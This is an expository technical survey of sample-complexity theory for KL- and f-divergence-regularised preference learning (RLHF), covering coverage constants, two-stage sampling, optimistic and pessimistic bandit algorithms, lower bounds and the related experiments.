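In their 2026 paper on f-divergences, Wu and colleagues reach the general weights π0/f''(u) by differentiating the optimal policy directly. They give two versions of the result. One is an upper bound for errors of any size, which again contains η and γ. The other concerns a reward with parameters θ, such as the coefficients of a linear model. The second derivative of the penalised score at the true parameters is

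−η · E over prompts of [W · Cov(∇r)], with W = Σ w(a),

where the covariance is over responses drawn with probabilities w(a)/W. If the learner's parameters are off by a small vector v, the reward errors are approximately Δ(a) = v·∇r(a). Half the second derivative in the direction v is then the identity above with the weights at r*, including the ½. Wu and colleagues use the normalised weights w(a)/W as a sampling distribution in one of their online algorithms.

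None of these constants affects the rates. After n comparisons, a typical estimate's average squared error is proportional to 1/n, so a loss proportional to the squared error also falls as 1/n. A factor of two in the loss changes the number of comparisons needed by the same factor, whether the required loss is 0.1 or 0.001.

### The factors C and M

To compare penalties, Wu and colleagues summarise each one's weights in two numbers:

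- C is the largest value of 1/(u·f''(u)).
- M is the largest average of 1/f''(u) under π0.

Both maxima are taken over all prompts and all rewards in the learner's class, including mixtures of those rewards. Since w(a) = π(a)/(u·f''(u)), each weight is at most C times the policy's probability. The total weight is at most M because W is the average of 1/f''(u) under π0. C and M appear as multiplicative factors in the guarantees for the paper's two online algorithms, one that adds an exploration bonus and one that samples from the normalised weights.

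M is never larger than C, because 1/f''(u) = u · 1/(u·f''(u)) ≤ C·u and u averages 1 under π0. The table gives the values for the four penalties in the paper's comparison. One of them, u log u − log u, is the sum of reverse and forward KL.

| Penalty | 1/(u·f''(u)) | 1/f''(u) | C | M | f''(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u log u − log u | u/(1 + u) | u²/(1 + u) | below 1 | below 1 | 2 |
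| Mixed chi-squared | 1/(1 + 2u) | u/(1 + 2u) | below 1 | at most 1/3 | 3 |
| Forward KL | u | u² | at least M | at least 1 | 1 |

For reverse KL, u·f''(u) equals 1 at every ratio, so C is 1, and M is 1 because u averages 1. For the second and third penalties, 1/(u·f''(u)) is below 1 at every positive ratio, so C and M are both below 1. The sharper limit of 1/3 for mixed chi-squared holds because u/(1 + 2u) is concave, so its average cannot exceed its value at u = 1.

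For forward KL, M is the largest average of u². Since u averages 1, the average of u² is at least 1, and so is M. M − 1 is exactly the largest chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², between an optimal policy and π0. For a given reward, the value that enters C is the largest ratio u of any response. If η is above 1 and one rare response a has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0, this ratio is roughly (1 − 1/η)/π0(a), which grows without limit as π0(a) shrinks.

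Wu and colleagues conclude that mixed chi-squared and u log u − log u have tighter guarantees than reverse KL, and that forward KL has looser ones. They report that simulations support the ranking. With 10 possible responses and a 25-parameter reward, mixed chi-squared and u log u − log u both had smaller suboptimality than reverse KL.

### Smaller factors mostly reflect a stronger penalty

C and M depend on the scale of f as well as its shape. Tripling f triples its curvature and divides both factors by three, without changing the family of policies the learner can reach by adjusting η. Reverse KL at three times the strength, 3u log u, has C = M = 1/3. Mixed chi-squared has an M of at most 1/3, and a C of at least 1/3 because some response always has a ratio of 1 or less. So reverse KL with a smaller η can achieve most of mixed chi-squared's gains on these measures.

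A more general argument shows that the gain disappears when the penalties are put on a common scale. Reward classes usually include a constant reward, such as a linear model with all coefficients zero. The best policy for a constant reward is π0 itself, so every ratio is 1, and both C and M must be at least 1/f''(1). Dividing each f by its f''(1) makes all the penalties agree near the reference policy, and then no penalty can have a C or M below 1. Reverse KL has exactly 1 for both, so by this measure it is the best smooth penalty, the opposite of the paper's ranking.

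After this rescaling, mixed chi-squared has an M of 1, and its C is the largest value of 3/(1 + 2u), which is above 1 whenever the policy moves and approaches 3 if the policy almost stops producing some response. For u log u − log u, C and M are both at least 1, and both exceed 1 once the policy moves.

The simulations used the unscaled functions, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. A stronger penalty lowers regularised suboptimality by itself, because the best policy stays closer to π0 and the learner has less to learn.

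### An error of 0.1 in the rare-response example

C and M are also worst cases over responses, and a particular error may cost far less. Return to the example with η = 3 and one rare good response. Suppose the learner misjudges the rare response's reward by 0.1 and knows the others exactly. With w₁ as the weight of the rare response and w₀ as the total weight of the others, the identity simplifies to

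loss = (η/2) · 0.1² · w₁w₀/(w₁ + w₀).

The fraction is always smaller than either weight, so a huge weight on one side does no harm if the other side's weight is small. The table gives the loss calculated with the weights at the true reward, and the exact loss when the learner estimates the rare response's reward as 0.9 or 1.1. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from experiments.

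| Penalty, η = 3 | w₁ | w₀ | Loss, weights at r* | Exact loss, estimate 0.9 | Exact loss, estimate 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.004 | 0.33 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| Mixed chi-squared, divided by 3 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Reverse KL | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
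| Forward KL | 45 | 0.11 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |

In its usual form, mixed chi-squared has a loss about 35 times smaller than reverse KL's. After rescaling, its loss is still about 10 times smaller. This remaining gap comes from the shape of the penalty, but each loss is measured against a different target. Rescaled mixed chi-squared raises the good response's probability only to 4.7%, compared with 17% under reverse KL.

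Forward KL has a total weight of about 45, and the rare response's ratio of 67 means that C is at least 67. The upper bound that uses C is about 1.4, more than the whole range of the reward, but the actual loss is about 0.0016, slightly below reverse KL's. Nearly all of forward KL's weight sits on the rare response, so Δ̄ nearly equals the error on that response, and the large weight multiplies a tiny deviation. The rare response already has two-thirds of the probability, and the small weight on the other responses limits how much more it can take from them.

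Forward KL's large weights do increase the loss when two rare responses compete. Suppose we split the good response into two, each with a reference probability of 0.005 and a reward of 1, and the learner misjudges only one. For an error of 0.001, forward KL loses roughly 150 times as much as reverse KL. For an overestimate of 0.1, it loses only about four times as much (0.0054 against 0.0014).

The ratio falls because forward KL's weights change quickly. With the weights at the true reward, the identity would predict a loss of 0.17 for the larger error, about 30 times the actual loss. An overestimate of 0.1 is enough to move nearly all the probability from one rare response to the other, which leaves little more to move. For forward KL at this η, the approximation holds only for errors well below 0.005, whereas for reverse KL it is still reasonable at 0.1.

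### Comparing penalties that reach the same policy

A fairer test is to choose η separately for each penalty so that all of them have the same target. In the example with a single rare response, reverse KL at η = 3 raises its probability to 17%. The table shows the η each penalty needs to reach the same policy, the loss from an error of 0.1, and the products ηC and ηM, which appear in the guarantees. C and M are evaluated only at this reward, so the true maxima could be larger.

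| Penalty | η for a 17% target | Loss from an error of 0.1 | η × C | η × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed chi-squared | 35 | 0.0008 | 13 | 11 |
| Reverse KL | 3 | 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| Forward KL | 1.1 | 0.003 | 19 | 4 |

Rescaling f does not affect this comparison, because it only changes the η required. Mixed chi-squared now loses less than half as much as reverse KL, and forward KL loses about 1.5 times as much as reverse KL. Half chi-squared needs an η of 16 and also loses about 0.0008, but Wu and colleagues' theorems exclude it because it can set probabilities to zero.

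The order follows the curvature at the point the policy has reached. The rare response is now 17 times as likely as it was under π0. At that ratio the chi-squared penalties steepen fastest relative to their overall strength, so a reward error moves the policy least under them. The products with C and M give a different order, with reverse KL first and mixed chi-squared about four times worse. These products are valid upper bounds on the loss, but they describe the response and reward for which each penalty does worst, while the actual loss here depends on the one response the learner misjudged.

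## How many samples reverse KL needs

The squared-error identity gives the loss for a known reward error, so a sample guarantee must also bound that error. The learner fits its reward to responses from one policy, but under reverse KL the identity averages the error over responses from a second policy, which lies between the learned policy and the best one. Much of the work in proving a fast rate goes into bounding the error under the second policy using data from the first.

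### The 1/ε² analysis

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* analysed the KL-penalised objective for rewards that are linear in d features of the prompt and response. Its online algorithm collects comparisons in batches, and each comparison pairs a response from a main policy with one from a helper policy. The main policy is optimal for the current reward estimate, and the helper only makes the comparisons informative. If existing data already cover the best policy's responses, the helper is π0. Otherwise the algorithm considers policies close enough to the main one that the data cannot yet rule them out as optimal, and picks the one that differs from it in the direction that past comparisons have measured least. The guarantee covers only the main policy's score, so poor answers from the helper do not affect it.

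The proof gives a bound on the loss that is linear in the possible size of the reward error. After n comparisons this size is of order d/√n, so reducing the loss to ε takes about d²/ε² comparisons. For d = 10 features and ε = 0.01, that is a million comparisons, ignoring constants.

Under reverse KL, the identity restores a bound that is quadratic in the reward error. If the error is at most δ on every response, including those π0 almost never gives, the loss is at most ηδ²/2. Comparisons of responses sampled from π0 do not directly guarantee that condition.

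The paper's experiments tested training on repeated rounds of fresh preference data but did not test the rate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, and the method beat ordinary DPO.

### Sampling in two stages

In their 2024 analysis, Zhao and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by collecting data twice. Their algorithm for comparisons has five steps:

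1. Draw m prompts, sample two responses to each from π0, and ask people which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward r̂0 to these answers by maximum likelihood.
3. Form the intermediate policy, which is π0·exp(η·r̂0), rescaled to sum to one.
4. Draw n new prompts, sample two responses to each from the intermediate policy, and collect preferences again.
5. Refit the reward to all m + n comparisons and output the best policy for it.

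Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary RLHF, so the algorithm only adds one round of labelling. The version for ratings uses one response per prompt and fits the reward by least squares.

The guarantee depends on a coverage number D². For any two reward functions in the learner's class, the squared difference on any single response is at most D² times the average squared difference under π0. If D² is small, two rewards that agree on typical responses cannot differ much on a rare one. For comparisons, the definition first removes a constant shift for each prompt, because it does not affect them. With linear rewards, D² can be as small as order d, but only if π0 spreads its responses well across the features. Developers do not choose a fine-tuned model for that property, so D² could be much larger when such a model serves as π0.

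The theorem requires m to be of order η²D²·log N and n to be of order (η/ε)·log N, where N is the covering number of the reward class. The first m samples reduce the average squared error under π0 to about log N/m. By the definition of D², the squared error on any response is then at most about D²·log N/m. For the stated m this bound is about 1/η², so no reward error exceeds about 1/η.

With errors that small, every policy on the path between the final policy and the best one gives each response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it. Samples from the intermediate policy therefore represent all of these policies well. The loss falls as η·log N/n, so n of order η/ε is enough for a loss of ε. The final fit reuses the first m samples because they keep the error below 1/η on responses that the intermediate policy rarely gives.

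If the learner instead drew every sample from π0, the loss would be about ηD²·log N/n by the definition of D², so the total number of samples needed would be proportional to D². In the two-stage algorithm, D² affects only m. The table compares the two approaches for D² = 100, leaving out constants and log N.

| η | ε | First stage, η²D² | Second stage, η/ε | All samples from π0, ηD²/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
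| 5 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The number of samples needed in the first stage grows with the square of η but does not depend on ε. This stage accounts for most of the samples until ε falls below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.002 for η = 5 and 0.0002 for η = 50. With a weak penalty, a developer would see the 1/ε rate only at very high accuracy.

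The additive form also depends on the measure of coverage. Zhao and colleagues consider a second measure, the largest density ratio of any policy within a certain KL distance of π0. Under that measure, their sample count is this ratio times η/ε. They leave open whether an additive version exists.

The constants in the bound are large. For ratings between 0 and B, the proof requires m to be at least 128·η²D²B²·log(2N/p), where p is the allowed probability of failure. With η = 5, D² = 100 and B = 1, this is 320,000 times the logarithm. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on online learning that open-source developers have built strong chatbots with direct preference methods on fewer than 100,000 samples. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of samples needed scales with η, D² and ε, but not for deciding how many labels to collect.

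Zhao and colleagues also ran a small simulation with five possible responses and rewards built from 10-dimensional vectors. Splitting the samples equally between the two stages gave a much smaller loss than drawing them all from the reference policy π0. But π0 was uniform over the five responses, so the simulation does not test the hard case, in which π0 rarely gives the responses that matter.

### The extra cost of comparisons

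When the feedback consists of comparisons, both m and n grow by a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the reward. The factor arises because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. The outcome of a comparison depends on the reward gap z only through the preference probability σ(z), whose slope is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.20 at z = 1 and 0.007 at z = 5. People choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so it takes a great many labels to tell these gaps apart.

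The theorem treats every pair as if it had the largest possible gap. This gives a factor of 2.7 for B = 1, 148 for B = 5 and about 22,000 for B = 10. Two responses from the same policy often have similar rewards, so the factor should typically be much smaller.

The published proof contains a slip here. It bounds the squared difference between two preference probabilities using the slope of the sigmoid, but the slope should be squared, which would make the factor e^(2B). The stated e^B is still right up to a constant, because an earlier line of the derivation contains the Hellinger distance between the two preference distributions, which depends on the slope only to the first power.

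### The lower bound

Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than the rate in the second stage. For η above 4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least about

min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N

samples on some problem, whether the feedback consists of ratings or comparisons.

The hard problem has M prompts and two possible responses to each, which π0 gives with equal probability. For each prompt, one response is better by a small amount c, and the learner does not know which. Learning which response is better for one prompt does not help with the others, so there are 2^M possible reward functions and log N is proportional to M. Finding the better response takes about 1/c² observations per prompt, or M/c² in total.

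A learner that has not identified the better response can do little better than give each response a probability of 50%. Under the penalty, its loss is then about ηc²/8 when ηc is small and about c/2 when ηc is large. The hardest gap c for a learner aiming at a loss of ε is therefore of order √(ε/η) in the first case and ε in the second. Substituting these into M/c² gives ηM/ε and M/ε². The proof switches between the two cases at ε = 1/(64η).

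The fast rate therefore exists only when ε is small compared with 1/η. In that range the penalty cuts the number of samples by a factor of about 1/(ηε). For ε = 0.01 and η = 5, the lower bound falls from 10,000 to 500, ignoring log N. For ε = 0.01, there is no saving at η = 100 or with any weaker penalty. If the penalty is made ten times weaker, the fast rate begins at an ε ten times smaller.

The lower bound has no term like η²D². For η = 50, ε = 0.01 and D² = 100, it is 5,000 samples, while the two-stage algorithm uses 255,000, nearly all in the first stage. The lower bound and the algorithm's upper bound agree only when ε is below about 1/(ηD²).

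### Logarithmic regret through optimism

In their 2025 paper on online learning, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage condition with an exploration bonus. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), updates the policy after every response. In each round it

- fits the reward by least squares to all the ratings so far,
- adds a bonus to each response, which is large where reward functions that still fit the data disagree,
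- uses the policy π0·exp(η·(estimate + bonus)), rescaled, for the next response.

With high probability, the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward on every response, so the learner is called "optimistic".

Optimism solves the problem of which policy's responses the identity averages over, because it makes every error an overestimate. As the reward moves from the true one to the optimistic one, the policy shifts steadily towards the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error rises. It is highest at the end of this path, under the policy that the learner runs. The loss in each round is therefore at most η times the average squared error on the learner's own responses, which are the ones it collects feedback on.

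The squared error is at most four times the squared bonus. The bonus in round t shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so the sum of squared bonuses over T rounds grows like log T. Earlier proofs added up the bonuses themselves, and the sum of 1/√t grows like 2√T. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/t is about 14 and the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000.

The regret is of order η·d_E·log(N·T), where d_E is the eluder dimension. Zhao and colleagues convert this into a sample complexity of about η·d_E·log N/ε, with no condition on π0. The eluder dimension replaces the coverage number and multiplies the whole bound. Their analysis is for ratings, but they expect known techniques to extend it to comparisons. The bonus would be hard to compute for a language model, which is one reason researchers are interested in learning without it.

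The same paper extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situation the learner faces next. A KL penalty applies at each of H steps. The learner works backwards from the last step, estimating each action's total future score and adding a bonus at every step.

The proof compares the best policy with the learned one by swapping in the learned policy one step at a time. Two successive mixtures differ at a single step, so the difference between their scores is a bandit loss, with the best achievable future score as the reward. Each swap therefore contributes a squared error, whereas the usual decomposition adds up unsquared errors and gives √T regret. The regret here is of order η·H²·d_E·log(N·T·H), with d_E now summed over the steps. The result assumes that the learner's function class contains the true future scores, and that it still contains the scores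 after one step of the backward calculation. This is a demanding condition for a neural network.

### Where the two regimes meet

These upper bounds apply to large classes of rewards, and they do not match the lower bounds in every quantity. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nearly solves the simplest problem, which has no prompts, K possible responses ("arms") and noisy ratings. It uses a version of KL-UCB whose bonus depends only on how often the learner has tried each arm. Up to logarithms of K and of the failure probability, its results are as follows.

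| Penalty | Regret of KL-UCB | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | ηK·log²T | ηK·log(T/(η²K)) |
| η above √(T/K) | √(KT·log T) | √(KT) |

When the penalty is strong, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from requiring their upper bound to hold with high probability over all rounds, and a bound on the average regret might avoid it. Zhao and colleagues' general analysis of KL-UCB would give ηK²·log²T for this problem, so Ji and colleagues' upper bound is smaller by a factor of K.

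The standard hard bandit problem, in which one unknown arm out of K has a slightly higher reward, is too easy here. If π0 is uniform and the penalty is strong, every good policy gives each arm a probability of about 1/K, so misjudging one arm lowers the objective very little. Ji and colleagues instead hide the rewards of half the arms at once, so that these small losses add up.

The two regimes also appear one after the other within a single run. After t rounds the learner has tried each arm about t/K times, so it cannot detect reward gaps smaller than about Δ = √(K/t). Mistakes of this size add about Δ per round to the regret without a penalty, and about ηΔ² = ηK/t with it, once ηΔ is below 1. The two amounts are equal at t = η²K. Before that round, the regret grows like √(Kt), as it would without a penalty, and afterwards it grows only logarithmically. If a run of T rounds ends before round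 η²K, that is, if η exceeds √(T/K), the penalty never helps.

The table uses K = 4 and T = 1,000,000, so √(T/K) is 500. It sums the smaller of the two costs over all rounds. The figures are rough and omit constants, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| η | Round at which the fast phase begins | Approximate total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 220 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 680 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 2,100 |
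| 500 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| No penalty | never | 4,000 |

Ji and colleagues simulated KL-UCB with the same K, T and values of η. They gave two arms rewards of Δ and 2Δ and the other two a reward of 0, and for each η took the worst regret over many values of Δ. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and more sharply for smaller η, as the calculation predicts. The change was gradual, so a plot of regret from a real run would not show a clear switch at round η²K.

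A similar formula holds for problems with many steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. The number of queries it needs is, up to logarithms,

K·H³·min(η/ε, 1/ε²),

where H is the effective number of steps and K is the size of the problem, which reduces to the number of arms when there is one step. The best earlier bounds for the fast regime grew like H⁵. The penalty therefore changes the dependence on ε without making long problems any harder than they are for ordinary reinforcement learning.

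Under reverse KL the loss equals KL(π̂‖π*)/η, so the switch to the fast rate at ε = 1/η happens only once the learned policy is within a KL divergence of about 1 from the best policy. For comparison, a policy that always gives the same answer is at a divergence of 1 if the best policy gives that answer 37% of the time.

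## Learning from a fixed dataset: when coverage matters and when it does not

KL-UCB chooses which responses people rate, but developers often have only a fixed dataset, collected from the reference policy π0 before training, and cannot ask for more. In the offline problem that theorists study, the data are n prompts, a response to each drawn from π0, and a noisy rating of each response. Under reverse KL, the squared-error identity averages the reward error over the responses of a policy between the learned one and the best one. That policy may favour responses that π0 rarely gives, and the data contain few ratings of those. Coverage conditions limit how large this mismatch between the two policies can be.

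### Two measures of coverage

The simpler measure of coverage is the density ratio π(a|x)/π0(a|x). All-policy coverage is the largest value of this ratio over all prompts, responses and policies the learner might consider. Single-policy coverage, C*, is the largest value for the best policy π* alone. Under reverse KL with rewards between 0 and 1, C* is at most e^η.

The other measure is D², the coverage number from the analysis of two-stage sampling. It depends on the reward class. For a response a to a prompt x, D²(x,a) is the largest ratio, over pairs of reward functions in the class, of their squared difference on that response to their average squared difference under π0. The all-policy D² is the maximum of D²(x,a) over all prompts and responses. The single-policy D*² is the average of D²(x,a) over the responses of π*.

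Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, and the good response has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. The penalty is reverse KL with η = 3. If the reward of each response can take any value regardless of the others, D²(a) is 1/π0(a).

| Response | π0 | π* | Density ratio | D²(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Good | 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.9 | 100 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.84 | 1,000 |

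C* is 16.9 and D*² is 18.5, but both all-policy measures are 1,000, because a policy that always gave the nonsensical response would have that ratio. If the reference probability of that response were one in a million, the all-policy measures would rise to a million, while C* and D*² would stay almost the same. Nearly every string of words is a rare and useless answer to a given prompt, so all-policy coverage is a very demanding condition for a language model.

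With separate rewards, D*² is the sum of the density ratios of all the responses, so it grows with their number. In a 2025 paper on offline learning, Zhao and colleagues construct examples in which D*² is larger than C* and others in which it is smaller. In one example, many rare responses have unrelated rewards, and D*² exceeds C* by a factor proportional to the number of responses. In another, there are three responses, and the reward of the third is always the sum of the other two. If π0 gives the third response with probability 1/1,000 and η is 6.9, the best policy gives it half the time, so C* is 500. D*² is at most 12, because ratings of the two common responses determine the reward of the rare one. Coverage in the D² sense can therefore be good even when π0 almost never gives the best response, if the reward generalises from common responses to rare ones. For neural reward models,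 researchers can only approximate D²(x,a) with heuristics.

### Pessimism under reverse KL

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for reverse KL, called KL-PCB (for "pessimistic contextual bandit"), has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the ratings by least squares.
2. Subtract an uncertainty term, β·√D²(x,a), from the estimate for each response. Here β² is about 43·log(2N/p)/n, where N is again the covering number and p the allowed probability of failure.
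3. Output the policy π0·exp(η·(lowered estimate)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

With probability at least 1 − p, the lowered estimate is at or below the true reward on every response. Theorists call a learner that uses such a lowered estimate "pessimistic".

Pessimism removes the in-between policy from the bound. As in the derivation of the identity, let the reward at stage t be r* + tΔ, where Δ is now the error of the lowered estimate. Let G(t) be the average of Δ² under the optimal policy for that reward. As t rises, the reverse KL policy shifts probability towards responses with higher Δ, and differentiating gives, for each prompt,

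G'(t) = η · [E(Δ³) − E(Δ²)·E(Δ)],

with the averages taken under the policy at stage t. The expression in brackets is the covariance between Δ² and Δ. If Δ is never positive, the responses with the largest Δ² are those with the lowest Δ, so the covariance cannot be positive and G can only fall. Its largest value is at t = 0, where the policy is π*. The loss is therefore at most η times the average squared error over the best policy's responses. KL-UCB's optimism has the opposite effect, since there the largest average occurs under the learner's own policy.

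The total error on a response is at most twice the uncertainty term, since the fit and the subtraction each add at most one such term. The loss is therefore at most 4ηβ²D*², so about ηD*²·log N/ε samples are enough for a loss of ε. The 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues gives the same formula for samples from π0, but with the all-policy D² in place of D*². In the three-response example at ε = 0.01, using D*² instead of D² lowers the number of samples from 300,000 to about 5,600, leaving out log N and constants. The constants total about 170, so the proof guarantees this loss only with close to a million samples, times a logarithmic factor.

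Earlier pessimistic algorithms for this objective, including one in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had guarantees that required 1/ε² samples. In those proofs, the penalty terms of the two policies cancel, which leaves the average error under π* instead of its square.

The example also shows why underestimating the reward of a rare response is the safer mistake. In 1,000 samples, the nonsensical response appears about once, so its estimated reward could easily be wrong by 1. If the estimate is 1 too high, the policy gives nonsense 1.7% of the time instead of 0.08%, and the penalised score falls by 0.011. If the estimate is 1 too low, the score falls by only 0.0002. Underestimating the reward of a good response lowers the score more, so the data must still cover the responses that π* gives.

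### The price of poor coverage

Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage under reverse KL. For η above 2.8, any C* between 2 and e^(η/4), and small enough ε, there is a problem on which every algorithm needs at least about

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C* · log N

samples. The hard problem has many prompts with two responses each. π0 gives the first response with probability 1/C*, and for each prompt the learner does not know whether its reward is slightly above or slightly below 0.5. The other response has a lower reward, chosen to offset the first one's rarity, so the best policy gives each response about half the time. The uncertain response therefore makes up half of the best policy's answers but only 1/C* of the data, and the learner needs about C* times as much data to judge it.

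The upper bound contains D*² and the lower bound contains C*, which leaves a gap. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed it for problems with S prompts and K responses whose rewards are all separate. They showed that a version of KL-PCB needs about ηSKC*/ε samples and that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. For one prompt with ten responses, earlier results put the worst case anywhere between ηC*/ε and 100·ηC*/ε, and the correct figure is 10·ηC*/ε. Their version subtracts a smaller uncertainty term than the general algorithm, whose term has to allow for every function in the class at once. When rewards are separate, a term proportional to one over the square root of the number of ratings for that response is enough.

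Ji and colleagues also show that when the penalty is weak, with η above about √(n/(SKC*)), the worst-case loss stops growing with η and stays at about √(SKC*/n). With one prompt, ten responses, C* = 10 and 10,000 samples, the threshold is η = 10. Ignoring constants, the loss is 0.03 at η = 3 and 0.1 at any η of 10 or more. The hard problems for weak penalties have many equally good responses, because a low C* forces the best policy to spread out. If π0 is uniform over K responses, π* cannot give any of them a probability above C*/K, so it must spread over at least K/C* of them.

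### Strongly convex penalties need no coverage

Under an α-strongly convex penalty, such as chi-squared or mixed chi-squared, the learner does not need pessimism. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for these penalties, f-CB, fits the reward by least squares and outputs the policy that maximises the estimated reward minus the penalty. It needs about

η·log N/(αε)

samples, and neither C* nor D*² appears in the bound.

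The reason is that the squared-error identity bounds the loss for these penalties by the average squared error under π0. Because the ratings also come from π0, least squares reduces this same average at a rate of log N/n.

A rough calculation with separate rewards shows how lower curvature brings coverage back. After n samples for one prompt, the learner has about nπ0(a) ratings of response a. If the noise in each rating has a variance of 1, the squared error of the average rating is about 1/(nπ0(a)). Multiplying this by the weight π0(a)/f''(u) cancels the reference probability, so for small errors each response adds at most about

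η/(2n·f''(u))

to the loss. Under half chi-squared, this is the same for every response, however rare it is in the data. Under reverse KL it is proportional to u, so the good response in the example, which is now 17 times as likely as before, adds 17 times as much as a response whose probability has not changed. Under forward KL it is proportional to u².

Zhao and colleagues prove the matching lower bound with half chi-squared multiplied by α, two responses per prompt and a uniform π0. The bound η·log N/(αε) is therefore the best possible for the whole class of α-strongly convex penalties, but a particular penalty may need fewer samples. For example, mixed chi-squared has a curvature of 1/u + 2, and only the 2 enters the bound, as α.

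In the example, half chi-squared needs η = 16 to reach the policy that reverse KL reaches at η = 3, so comparing this formula with the one for reverse KL at equal η would be misleading. With η = 16 and ε = 0.01, η/(αε) is 1,600, compared with about 5,600 for reverse KL, again without log N and constants. Chi-squared still needs fewer samples, but its advantage is much smaller than if we used its figure of 300 at η = 3.

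Both algorithms also work with comparisons if the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood. The sample counts keep the same form, so for strongly convex penalties the count is still η·log N/(αε), with no coverage assumption. For reverse KL, the theorem gives a bound that uses the smaller of D*² and C*, but the written proof derives only the D*² version.

### Experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions on three kinds of problem. They began with two-response bandits taken from their lower-bound proofs, using KL-PCB for reverse KL and f-CB for half chi-squared multiplied by α, and averaged each measurement over 100 trials. The fitted slopes of log loss against log n were close to −1 for both penalties, as expected if the loss falls like 1/n. The loss under reverse KL was higher when π0 covered the best policy poorly, while the loss under chi-squared did not change with π0.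 When they reduced α in proportion to 1/n, the loss stayed stable, as expected if it depends on 1/(αn).

The linear bandit experiment had 100 responses, each described by a random 20-dimensional vector, with a reward linear in that vector. Zhao and colleagues compared three reference policies:

- a uniform choice among all 100 responses,
- a uniform choice 10% of the time and otherwise one of the 4 worst responses,
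- a uniform choice 5% of the time and otherwise one of the 20 worst responses.

Under reverse KL, the loss curves for the three policies stayed a steady distance apart as n grew, while under chi-squared they nearly coincided once the dataset was large enough. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the difference between the two penalties, since the theory predicts that a constant factor separates the reverse KL curves but not the chi-squared curves.

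The last experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image served as a prompt, and the ten digits were the possible responses. One reference policy was uniform, and the other answered "0" half the time and chose uniformly otherwise. Under reverse KL, the two policies gave clearly different losses on small datasets, but the gap disappeared as the datasets grew. Under chi-squared, the gap closed sooner. MNIST is a weak test of coverage because the lopsided policy still gives each of the other nine digits 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the uniform policy. The shrinking gap under reverse KL also fits the theory less well than the linear bandit results do, since a fixed coverage factor would leave a constant distance between the curves on a logarithmic plot. None of the three experiments involved a language model.

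### Several reference models, and forward KL

The theorem for f-CB excludes forward KL, which is not strongly convex. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) give an early analysis of forward KL in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. They study training with several reference models at once, such as open models with different strengths, and penalise the weighted sum of the policy's divergences from each.

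Training with a penalty for diverging from several reference models reduces to ordinary training with one combined reference. Under reverse KL, the combined reference is the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Under forward KL, it is their weighted average. Suppose two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0002. The average is about 0.1, while the geometric mean is about 0.006 before rescaling. If either model gives a response zero probability, the geometric mean is zero, so reverse KL allows only responses that all the models can produce, while forward KL allows any response that at least one of them can produce.

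Aminian and colleagues bound the loss using a local form of density-ratio coverage, which considers only policies within a certain KL distance of the combined reference. With n samples, their bound falls as 1/n for reverse KL and as 1/√n for forward KL, so forward KL needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach a loss of ε. They conclude that reverse KL has better sample complexity for the penalised objective.

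However, the slower rate for forward KL comes from a step in the proof. Both derivations begin by bounding the loss by the sum of (π* − π̂)·(r* − r̂) over responses. For reverse KL, Aminian and colleagues express the change in the policy as a multiple of the reward error, which gives a squared error. For forward KL, they use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the sum by the size of the reward error times the size of the policy change. They then bound the policy change by a coverage constant, even though the policy change also shrinks as the reward error shrinks. The remaining factor is the root-mean-square reward error, which falls only like 1/√n.

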